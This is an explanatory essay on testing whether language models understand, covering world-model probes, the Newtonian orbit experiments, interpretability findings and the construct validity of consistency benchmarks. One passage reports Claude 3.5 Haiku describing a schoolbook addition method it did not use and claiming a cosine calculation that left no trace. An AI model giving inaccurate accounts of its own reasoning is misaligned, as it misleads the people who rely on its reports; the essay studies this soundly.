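Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". Later work suggests that this was partly due to how the networks were trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random-walk data six times instead of once, because performance was still improving after the first pass. A standard network then scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85 per cent of journeys when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent. Training a network to predict several turns ahead also helped it handle detours, but the evidence on compression is mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction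 and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a gain, while Teoh and colleagues found almost no change.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenge the conclusion more directly in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They found an accurate map in the internal computations of the original random-walk network, and traced most of its illegal turns to moments when it lost track of its position. Some of their evidence comes from behaviour alone. Journeys in the training data typically began nine moves from the destination, but those used to produce the strange map began a median of 32 moves away. When the researchers kept the same pairs of routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The two routes in each pair still met at the same intersection, so the score depended heavily on how hard the rest of the journey was.

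Long journeys therefore look like an auxiliary factor. The 2024 experiment with random errors did not rule this out, because it scattered isolated mistakes through otherwise correct journeys, and a driver with a good map who sometimes gets lost will make errors of a different kind. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering the map only in terms of the routes a model accepts, and the network failed by that definition. But their tests could not show whether it had a bad map or used a good one unreliably.

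### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a network is adapted to a new task. Any small set of examples fits many rules, so a learner must favour some over others when it goes beyond the examples. This preference is called its inductive bias. They reasoned that a model that has learned Newton's mechanics, for instance, should favour rules that depend on mass, position and velocity.

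Their test, the inductive bias probe, can be followed with the frog:

1. The tester writes down the states of the supposed world model, here the five pads.
2. The tester invents a task whose answer depends only on the state, for example by giving each pad a label of 0 or 1 at random, and prepares a small set of call sequences with the right labels.
3. The tester trains a copy of the model further on these examples, a step known as fine-tuning.
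4. The tester asks the adapted copy to label many other sequences.
5. The tester repeats this with 100 sets of labels and a fresh copy each time, then compares the answers.

If the examples give "right, right" the label 1, the copy should also give 1 to "right, stay, right", which leads to the same pad. If no example ends on the fifth pad, either label is acceptable there, but the copy should give the same one to every sequence that ends on that pad. The probe therefore checks consistency on a task that the model has only just learned.

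Across the 100 tasks, one score measures how often sequences with the same state get the same label, and a second measures how often sequences with different states get different labels. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. With five pads, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had predicted a legal next call every time in their original task. Scores were high with two pads and fell as the number of pads increased.

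The networks seemed to group together states that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues saw this clearly in the board game Othello, where a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often put pieces in the wrong places but produced a board with the right legal moves.

### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of planets very precisely because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, and his laws also applied to problems that Kepler's could not solve. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

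A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, with positions recorded at regular intervals. The model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

The probe used 100 tasks of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a simple function of the planet's Newtonian state. It compared the adapted networks with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state directly. The networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

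They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity itself, which follows the law

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then used 10,000 simulated systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of the network's predictions it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

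The experiment establishes that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. The rule they followed, if any, is unknown. Vafa and colleagues infer that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. This goes too far, because all five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set. A single function produced them all, so the differences between the formulas mostly show that the search found nothing stable to fit.

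### Does the tester look for the right rules?

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester must choose a world model in advance. A network that fails a test for Newton's mechanics may still have learned something else systematic. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits around a fixed sun. Networks given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, while networks given only the last two represented the force, as Newton did. The networks given 100 positions predicted the orbits more accurately.

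Liu and colleagues attribute the original failure partly to how the 2025 study encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. This plausibly explains why a network would have trouble with distances, and it has little to do with whether transformers can learn physics. But Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside their networks and did not run the inductive bias probe, so we do not know whether the Newtonian ones would pass it. They also gave the sun the same mass in every system, which makes the law easier to learn.

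### Does adaptation change what is being tested?

Fine-tuning alters a network, so it may itself cause a failure seen afterwards. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared ways of recovering the force. When they left the network unchanged and fitted a simple formula to its internal activity, the results correlated at 0.91 with the true force in new kinds of solar system. The correlation was 0.65 after they fine-tuned only the last layer, and 0.05 after full fine-tuning.

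They found the opposite problem with a supernova simulation that their networks had failed to learn to predict. The unchanged network gave a correlation of only 0.21 with the energy they were looking for, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. Adapting a network can therefore hide knowledge it already has or add knowledge it lacked.

Internò and colleagues attribute the damage in the orbit experiment to narrow data, since every example they used for fine-tuning had a star of the same mass. This fits the experiment on our own solar system, which has one sun, but doesn't explain the failure on 10,000 simulated systems, where the stars' masses varied tenfold. Vafa and colleagues had also varied the amount of fine-tuning in Othello from 10 steps to 500, and the transformer's scores changed little.

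A deeper disagreement concerns what the probe is meant to measure. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as something that takes in data and returns a way of making predictions, so they count the effects of adaptation as part of the result. That is reasonable for an engineer who plans to fine-tune the model anyway. But the probe then measures the model and the method of adaptation together, so a failure does not show what the model had learned beforehand.

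### Do the scores predict success on new tasks?

If the probe measures how well a model carries rules to new tasks, networks with higher scores should learn such tasks better. Vafa and colleagues tested this by training ten Othello networks, five of which had no earlier training on the game, to answer three new questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces. They combined the two probe scores into one and reported its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without the signs. Correlations calculated from the scores in their tables have those sizes but are all negative, so networks with higher combined scores did worse.

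Much of this comes from one inexperienced network that gave different labels to nearly everything, which inflated its combined score. The correlations are also negative among the five experienced networks alone, though five are too few to prove much. The problem is clearest in the transformers. The one that had never seen a game scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe, against 0.70 and 0.62 for the one trained on millions of games. Yet the experienced transformer correctly judged which player had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the inexperienced one. At least in Othello, a low score on the probe is poor evidence that a model will fail to use what it has learned.

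### Do small networks speak for large ones?

The taxi and orbit networks each learned one subject from one kind of data, so the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data and could be sure that a task was new. But a general-purpose model has also been trained on physics textbooks, and may handle a new problem by reasoning about it in words.

Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the leading commercial models of 2025, so they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a smaller test in the prompt. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt described the planet's orbit but did not identify the numbers as forces. The models predicted mostly poorly across the five solar systems tested.

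Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so the result suggests that they failed to recognise where it applied. De Regt ties understanding to success with new cases, so on his view this is a real shortcoming. But the task also required hundreds of precise calculations in a single answer, a heavy demand unrelated to recognising the law. A fairer test would have the model name the law first and let it run code. The test was also small, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

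### How these tests compare with ordinary consistency checks

The tests differ most in how much the tester has to know:

| Test | What the tester must know | What a failure rules out | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consistency check | One relation between correct answers | That all the answers are right | Frequent violations of that relation |
| Compression | Which histories lead to the same state | That the model's answers depend only on the state | That irrelevant history affects the answers |
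| Distinction | What each state allows | That the model separates the states correctly | That the model ignores the state |
| Inductive bias probe | All the states, and which new tasks fit them | That the adapted model always generalises by those states | That the model relies on answers stored for its original task |

The doctor with the puzzling patient can use only the first of these, because nobody can list every state a human body can be in. Open-ended requests raise the same difficulty, so *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) relies on the internal consistency of a model's responses rather than assuming a known set of states.

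A pass is more informative when the tester knows the subject's rules. A model that gives the same answer to everything can pass some ordinary checks, but it fails the distinction test. Memorised answers don't help either, because the tester invents the probe's labels at random after the model's original training. A model that passes must have learned to group situations much as the supposed rules do, although different rules could produce the same groups.

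A failure in these tests is harder to interpret than one in an ordinary check because it has more possible causes. It still shows that the model's behaviour departed from the rules, but the taxi network may have tracked its position incorrectly on an accurate map, and fine-tuning may have damaged the orbit network.

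## Evidence from inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found the taxi network's map by examining its internal computations, after behavioural tests had left it unclear whether the map existed. Mechanistic evidence like this, which concerns the computations that produce a model's outputs, can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. Language models are unusually open to this kind of study because researchers can record every number a model computes, change some of them and run the model again. However, the numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and none is labelled.

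### Finding a feature

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. We can picture a list of a thousand activations as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. Many researchers think a model represents a thing or a property as a direction in this space, which they call a feature. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents that thing or property.

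Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe. They collect texts that involve the property and texts that do not, and record the activations x for each. They then find weights w and a constant b for which w · x + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the rule also works on new texts, the activations carry information about the property.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find features that nobody thought to look for. This second network rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. According to the influential superposition hypothesis, such a tool is necessary because a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

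### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One feature became active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, when a text referred to it as "the colored bridge in SF", and when the model received a picture of it.

A feature for famous landmarks would also respond to all of these, so the researchers checked whether this one responded only to the bridge. Its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present, although similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the feature's name is misleading because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Both observations can be true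 if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. In that case, only a strong activation is good evidence that the text concerns the bridge.

Even a perfectly specific feature might have no effect on what the model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why correlation is not enough. An internal state R carries information about a thing z if

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

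where H(R) is our uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know about z. Any correlation satisfies this. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available where it was printed, and the map does not represent the ink. Yetman therefore adds three conditions. The system must be able to use the information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to z, and R must play a causal role in that behaviour.

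Researchers have to change the feature to test whether it has a causal role. When Templeton's team held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output changed from a statement that it had no physical form to a statement that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version altered this way that the public could use for 24 hours.

The experiment shows that the feature can control the model's output. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum without intervention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a more delicate intervention on a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with the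 ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". Random damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce that answer, so the model was almost certainly using the state as an intermediate step.

### Three tiers of understanding

We need a definition of understanding to judge whether these findings bear on it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of connections, much as Kvanvig and Grimm do. They distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects.

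The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, connects the different appearances of one thing. The bridge feature, for example, links a name, a description and a photograph. Anthropic researchers found something similar when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question.

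If a model uses the same features to handle a question in English and in French, its answers should usually match, and they should also match on related questions that nobody asked. But a false belief attached to a shared feature would also appear in every language that uses the feature. Finding shared features is therefore evidence that a model's answers are consistent in general, not that they are correct.

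The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects things that happen to go together, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco. Some of these connections are fixed during training, in the weights that link features. Others must change with the situation, and the best evidence for these comes from the board game Othello, in which a single move can turn over many of the opponent's discs.

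Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with openings withheld from training. Simple probes of the kind described above failed to find the board in its activations. More flexible probes succeeded, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but a flexible probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, simple probes could read the whole board almost perfectly.

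Both teams also altered the network's internal representation of the board, for example by changing the colour of a disc. The network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that it used the representation to choose its moves, but it did not always do so. It seemed to rely on the representation less near the end of a game, when Nanda's team suspected that simpler rules were enough.

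This evidence does not necessarily conflict with the finding of Vafa, Chang and colleagues that Othello networks often reconstructed the wrong board after fine-tuning. A network could represent the board well enough to choose moves and still fail to carry that ability over to a new task.

### From memorised sums to a general method

A model with principled understanding, the top tier, has a rule that connects many facts and no longer depends on having memorised them. The clearest case is the small network mentioned earlier that learned modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained it on sums that wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

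The network soon got nearly all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late, sudden improvement grokking.

Inside the network, Nanda and colleagues found a method based on rotation. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with every possible answer c. Leaving aside the weight given to each circle, the score for adding a and b is

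score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is the speed at which each circle turns. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, since the angle has then gone round a whole number of times. A slow circle barely distinguishes the right answer from its neighbours. A fast circle distinguishes neighbours better but also gives high scores to some distant numbers. The network combined five circles, and the table shows how the method works with three, using speeds chosen for illustration.

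| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.435 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.848 |

To find out when the method developed, the researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training. They measured how well memorisation worked alone by disabling the parts that performed the rotations, and how well the method worked alone by keeping only those parts. The network first memorised answers, then developed the method, and finally lost the memorised answers because its training penalised large weights. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase, when the method was already in place.

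A consistency check might require the network to give the same answer for 55 + 71 and 71 + 55. If both sums were in the training data, the network would have passed, first by recalling memorised answers and later by using the method. Testing with new sums distinguishes the finished network from the one that had only memorised, but it would have given a misleading result between those stages, while memorised answers still interfered.

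### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A large model may do arithmetic by combining many crude rules, rather than by using a stored table of answers or a single method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models as they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with no working. They found neurons that each applied one such rule. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons applied different rules, such as responding when a number was even. No single rule picked out the correct answer, 158, but together the rules gave it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

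In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule they had defined. When they switched off the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums generally fell less. The model could still answer many of the sums without any one rule because several rules contributed to each answer.

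Suppose such a model passes an inverse check by subtracting 68 from 226, adding 68 to the result and getting back to 226. About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others, so the two steps rely partly on different neurons. The pass is therefore better evidence than getting the same answer to the subtraction twice. But it gives little assurance about sums for which the rules combine less well, and a tester cannot tell from the outside which sums those are. The sums that the Llama model got wrong had more relevant rules on average than those it got right, but the rules added less to the score of the right answer.

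The modular addition network's method differs less from the language models' methods than you would expect from their names. That network also added up partial scores, none precise enough alone. We call its method general because the partial scores always combine to give the right answer, not because it uses one step while the language models use many.

Large models also seem to mix good mechanisms with poor ones. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. Two checks that look alike could therefore depend on mechanisms of very different quality.

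### An explanation that does not match the computation

When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found several paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and another worked out that its last digit was 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

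A check that compared the explanation with the answer would find no inconsistency, because the schoolbook method does give 95. GPT-4o's broken rhyme revealed a gap between explaining a concept and using it, but here the same kind of gap produced no inconsistency. Passing such a check shows that the model's explanation and calculation agree on this sum, but they could still disagree on a harder one.

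The mismatch is weak evidence that Claude does not understand addition. Claude described a correct way to add and was wrong only about which method it had used, and people cannot observe how their brains add either. The mismatch is much stronger evidence against relying on a model's account of its own reasoning to learn how it computes an answer. In another case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation.

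### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more radical example, comparing two small networks that each draw a skull. Each network receives the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the second network the same structure but random starting weights, then trained it in the usual way to copy the first one's picture, and the two skulls look identical.

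The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build the eyes, nose and mouth on top of it. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final output, after 12 layers of patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull. The researchers varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, some single weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while leaving a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture without producing any meaningful change like these.

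A tester might check whether points on the left of the skull have the same colours as the matching points on the right. Both networks would get the same score on this test and on any other that uses only inputs and outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations are equivalent under observation but disagree under intervention. Block made a similar point with a lookup table that was far too big to build, whereas these networks are small and have actually been built.

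Kumar and colleagues conclude that the trained network does not understand that the skull is symmetrical. They expect such networks to be worse at learning new things, because each half of the skull would have to be changed separately. That is plausible, but their experiments changed weights directly, and they left training a network on several skulls to future work. If they are right, the two networks should behave differently once each has to learn a new picture, and a test involving further training, like the inductive bias probe, could detect the difference.

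It is also unclear how far the example applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. They call this clear evidence that it used separate mechanisms for different objects. A single mechanism that some words disrupted would also explain the errors, so the evidence is weaker than they claim. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly, but they acknowledge that it might have acquired either one way of counting or enough separate ways to cover all the usual cases.

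### Explaining inconsistent answers

Mechanistic evidence can also show that a failed check has understated what a model can do. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments such as "all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits". Models were less likely to accept an equally valid argument if it had absurd premises, such as the claim that all apples are "vegetations". They could therefore fail a check that changed the words but kept the logic, and a tester might conclude that they had no grasp of the logic. Researchers found a mechanism inside the model that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could overwhelm it.

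In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict in vocabulary by giving definitions to six open models and asking for the word. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. A Qwen model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but chose "unilateralism" whenever it was one of four options. When told that the word began with u, the model produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples.

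This case was unusually clear, but the pattern was common. When models had failed to produce an English word in 21 attempts, giving them the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again without it. Giving them a wrong letter lowered the rate. The correct letter may have helped the models recall a stored word, but it also narrows the search for a word that fits the definition, and the researchers could not fully separate these explanations.

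They also compared the models' self-reports with signals computed directly from the models. Every computed signal helped to distinguish failed attempts at naming from successful ones, and two did so before the model produced any output. The models' stated confidence did no better than chance. But neither the signals nor the self-reports could reliably distinguish words the model would recognise from words it would not. A user could therefore use the signals to tell that an answer was likely to be wrong, but not to tell reliably whether the model knew the right one.

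### What looking inside leaves open

Someone can accept all of Beckmann and Queloz's evidence and still reject their account of understanding. A feature that links words to other words would not answer Bender and Koller's objection to training on text alone. A follower of de Regt would first want to know whether the model copes with new cases. Mechanistic evidence helps most in the dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, because Dr Decode had already said what kind of mechanism would count.

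Researchers have also examined only a small part of what models do. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some of the mechanisms it revealed might have been artifacts of the method. The doctor with the puzzling patient would need to know which mechanisms produced this diagnosis, and finding a good mechanism somewhere in the model would not tell her that.

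Failing to find a feature inside a network is also weak evidence that the feature is missing. The first simple probes of the Othello network did not find the board because the researchers had described the discs by colour, while the network represented them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does, so they also need an intervention to test whether the network uses it.

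Mechanistic evidence cannot replace behavioural evidence, because researchers need behaviour to identify what a mechanism is for. For example, they named the bridge feature after the inputs that activated it, and confirmed its role from the answers it changed. Nikankin and colleagues located the neurons for arithmetic using sums that the models got right. They also had to define the possible rules themselves, and they admit that a model's categories may differ from theirs. Millière and Rathkopf expect the two kinds of research to correct each other. They think researchers can use behaviour to decide which mechanisms to look for, then use what they find to divide up the tested abilities in better ways.

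### Mechanisms that are not human

Block's view that processing matters applies to real systems such as the skull networks, which behave identically but work very differently. But dismissing any mechanism that differs from ours would take his view too far. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a model with an unfamiliar but general method of addition is competent at addition, while one with a giant table of memorised sums is not, because the table is no help with a new sum.

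Block, who allowed that Martians could be intelligent, would accept that. Both views raise the question of how many cases a mechanism can handle beyond those that produced it. The modular addition network does well by this standard, even though people don't do modular addition by adding cosines. The Llama model does less well because its rules fail on some ordinary sums, and it would do no better if each rule were one that people use.

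Beckmann and Queloz ask for more than a sound mechanism. They accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but argue that people can override these shortcuts and that they look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They think language models do not look for such principles, so we have less reason to trust the models even when they have a sound mechanism. This is a good reason for caution about any particular answer, since a worse mechanism may have produced it. But it is a weaker reason to deny that the model understands anything, because a person who sometimes follows a bad habit against their better judgement still has that judgement.

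## When a consistency score counts as a measure of understanding

Most testers have only a score, without a map of the model's mechanisms or a full list of the subject's rules. Suppose a report on a new model includes the sentence "this model scores 0.9 on consistency, so it understands the concept". The writer is using a measurement to infer a property that nobody has observed directly. Psychologists have long inferred anxiety or intelligence from questionnaire answers in the same way. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

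### The origin in psychology

The classic statement of this idea is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to affect their test results. The paper gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That figure is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

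More results can decide whether the scores reflect anxiety or ambition. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. No single figure would settle the matter, but a theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern.

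A measure can also become more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Later, the readings proved so regular, and fitted so well with a theory of heat, that people trusted them over their own sense of touch. We might one day use consistency scores to correct our impressions of what a model understands, but the scores would first need to prove similarly regular and fit similarly well with a theory of understanding.

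### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. In Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, a property gets its meaning from a network of relations to other properties and to things we can observe, and a test is valid if its scores confirm those relations. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account applies validity to the interpretation of a score, which is valid if each of its steps has support. Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding. It requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

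| Account | What the sentence about the 0.9 would require |
|---|---|
| Nomological | A theory of how understanding relates to other abilities, and scores from many models that fit it |
| Inferential | Support for every step from the 0.9 to "understands" |
| Causal | Evidence that a grasp of the concept exists in the model and produces the consistent answers |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions for the steps of an inferential argument. Applied to the 0.9, the steps are:

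1. **From these questions to others like them.** The questions must be a large enough random sample, and the model must not have trained on them.
2. **From this check to other checks.** The model must be about as consistent on other kinds of check and with other ways of scoring.
3. **From consistency to understanding.** The checks must capture what is essential to understanding the concept.
4. **From understanding to a decision,** if someone plans to rely on the model. The decision must suit its purpose and must not be unfair or do wider harm.

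Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, which is unusable if any one of them fails. The second step is already weak, since the models that Mancoridis and Hitzig tested did very well on some checks and badly on others. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar problem with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt it using the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. A claim that one model is more consistent than another may therefore hold on new tests even though the figure of 0.9 does not. The third step is weaker still, because a model can be consistent by giving the same answer to every question.

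The causal account would require evidence like that from the modular addition network. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet find such evidence for something as broad as reasoning, and prefers the nomological account. Freiesleben also thinks the inferential account explains too little about what the property is, and Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical properties usually need the support of a nomological network.

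But validating a test by its place in a network is also a kind of consistency check, applied to scores instead of answers, and it has the same two weaknesses. Scores can fit together and still measure the wrong thing, and when they conflict with the theory, the conflict does not show whether the test or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben suggests doubting the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, although it could lead researchers to reject good tests and keep a wrong theory of understanding for some time.

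### What a consistency score should track

Suppose the concept being tested is haiku, defined only by syllable counts. A tester shows a model a poem and asks whether it is a haiku, then replaces one word with another that has the same number of syllables and asks again. The verdict should not change. If the model gives the same verdict on both poems in 90 per cent of such pairs, it scores 0.9.

*Content validity* is whether the questions fairly sample what the concept covers. A test that used only textbook haiku would leave out the near misses that expose misunderstandings. Even a good mixture of poems would test only judgments about whether a poem is a haiku, while someone who understands haiku can also write one and fix a flawed one.

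*Convergent validity* requires a consistency score to rise and fall with other measures of the same property, and *discriminant validity* requires it not to track measures of something else. The tester needs scores from many models to check either.

| If the score measures understanding of haiku, it should track | It should not track |
|---|---|
| Success at writing haiku on odd topics | How often the model says yes |
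| Success at repairing a spoiled haiku | Skill at following the answer format |
| Changing the verdict when an extra syllable spoils the poem | How little randomness the tester allows in the answers |
| Correct verdicts on newly written poems | Whether the poems were in the training data |

A model that calls every poem a haiku would score a perfect 1 on the original pairs but fail the check with the extra syllable. If many models did this, the score would correlate with how often a model answers yes, and the tester would know that the score measured the wrong thing.

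Even a high correlation in the left-hand column can mislead, because a generally better model tends to do better at everything. Suppose the consistency score correlates at 0.7 with success at writing haiku, but both correlate at 0.8 with overall ability. The correlation that remains between models of equal overall ability is

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Most of the apparent support has gone. What is left would be weak evidence that the score measures anything specific to haiku.

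Two measures of consistency may disagree. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues compared the probabilities that small models gave to answers about causes before and after paraphrasing. A Qwen model was among the less consistent when measured by how far the probabilities diverged, but the most consistent when measured by their correlation, which was above 0.7 for that model and averaged below 0.2 for the others. The likely reason is that some of the other models were guessing, so they gave the answers nearly even probabilities. Such probabilities cannot diverge much, but their small differences are mostly noise and so do not correlate. The researchers took the low correlations to confirm that the models lacked robust causal understanding, although several of the same models would have seemed fairly stable if judged only by divergence.

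### What benchmark designers check

Psychologists have often neglected this work themselves. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then reviewed. The reviewers found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. They also found evidence of construct validity in 53.4 per cent of the papers, a comparison with other benchmarks for a similar ability in 35.2 per cent, and a human baseline in 32.4 per cent.

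Only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On 100 independent questions, a score of 0.9 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so another model that scored 0.86 might be equally consistent.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. Still, the main gaps are too large for disagreements between reviewers to explain.

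Bean and colleagues recommend putting reworded questions into benchmarks, because models are sensitive to changes that an exam for people would never test. They judge GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid for school arithmetic, but want its designers to be clearer when they move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The sentence about the 0.9 contains a similar inference. One reason such inferences can fail, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue in their discussion of keystone sets, is that exams for people assume that test-takers misunderstand things the way people do.

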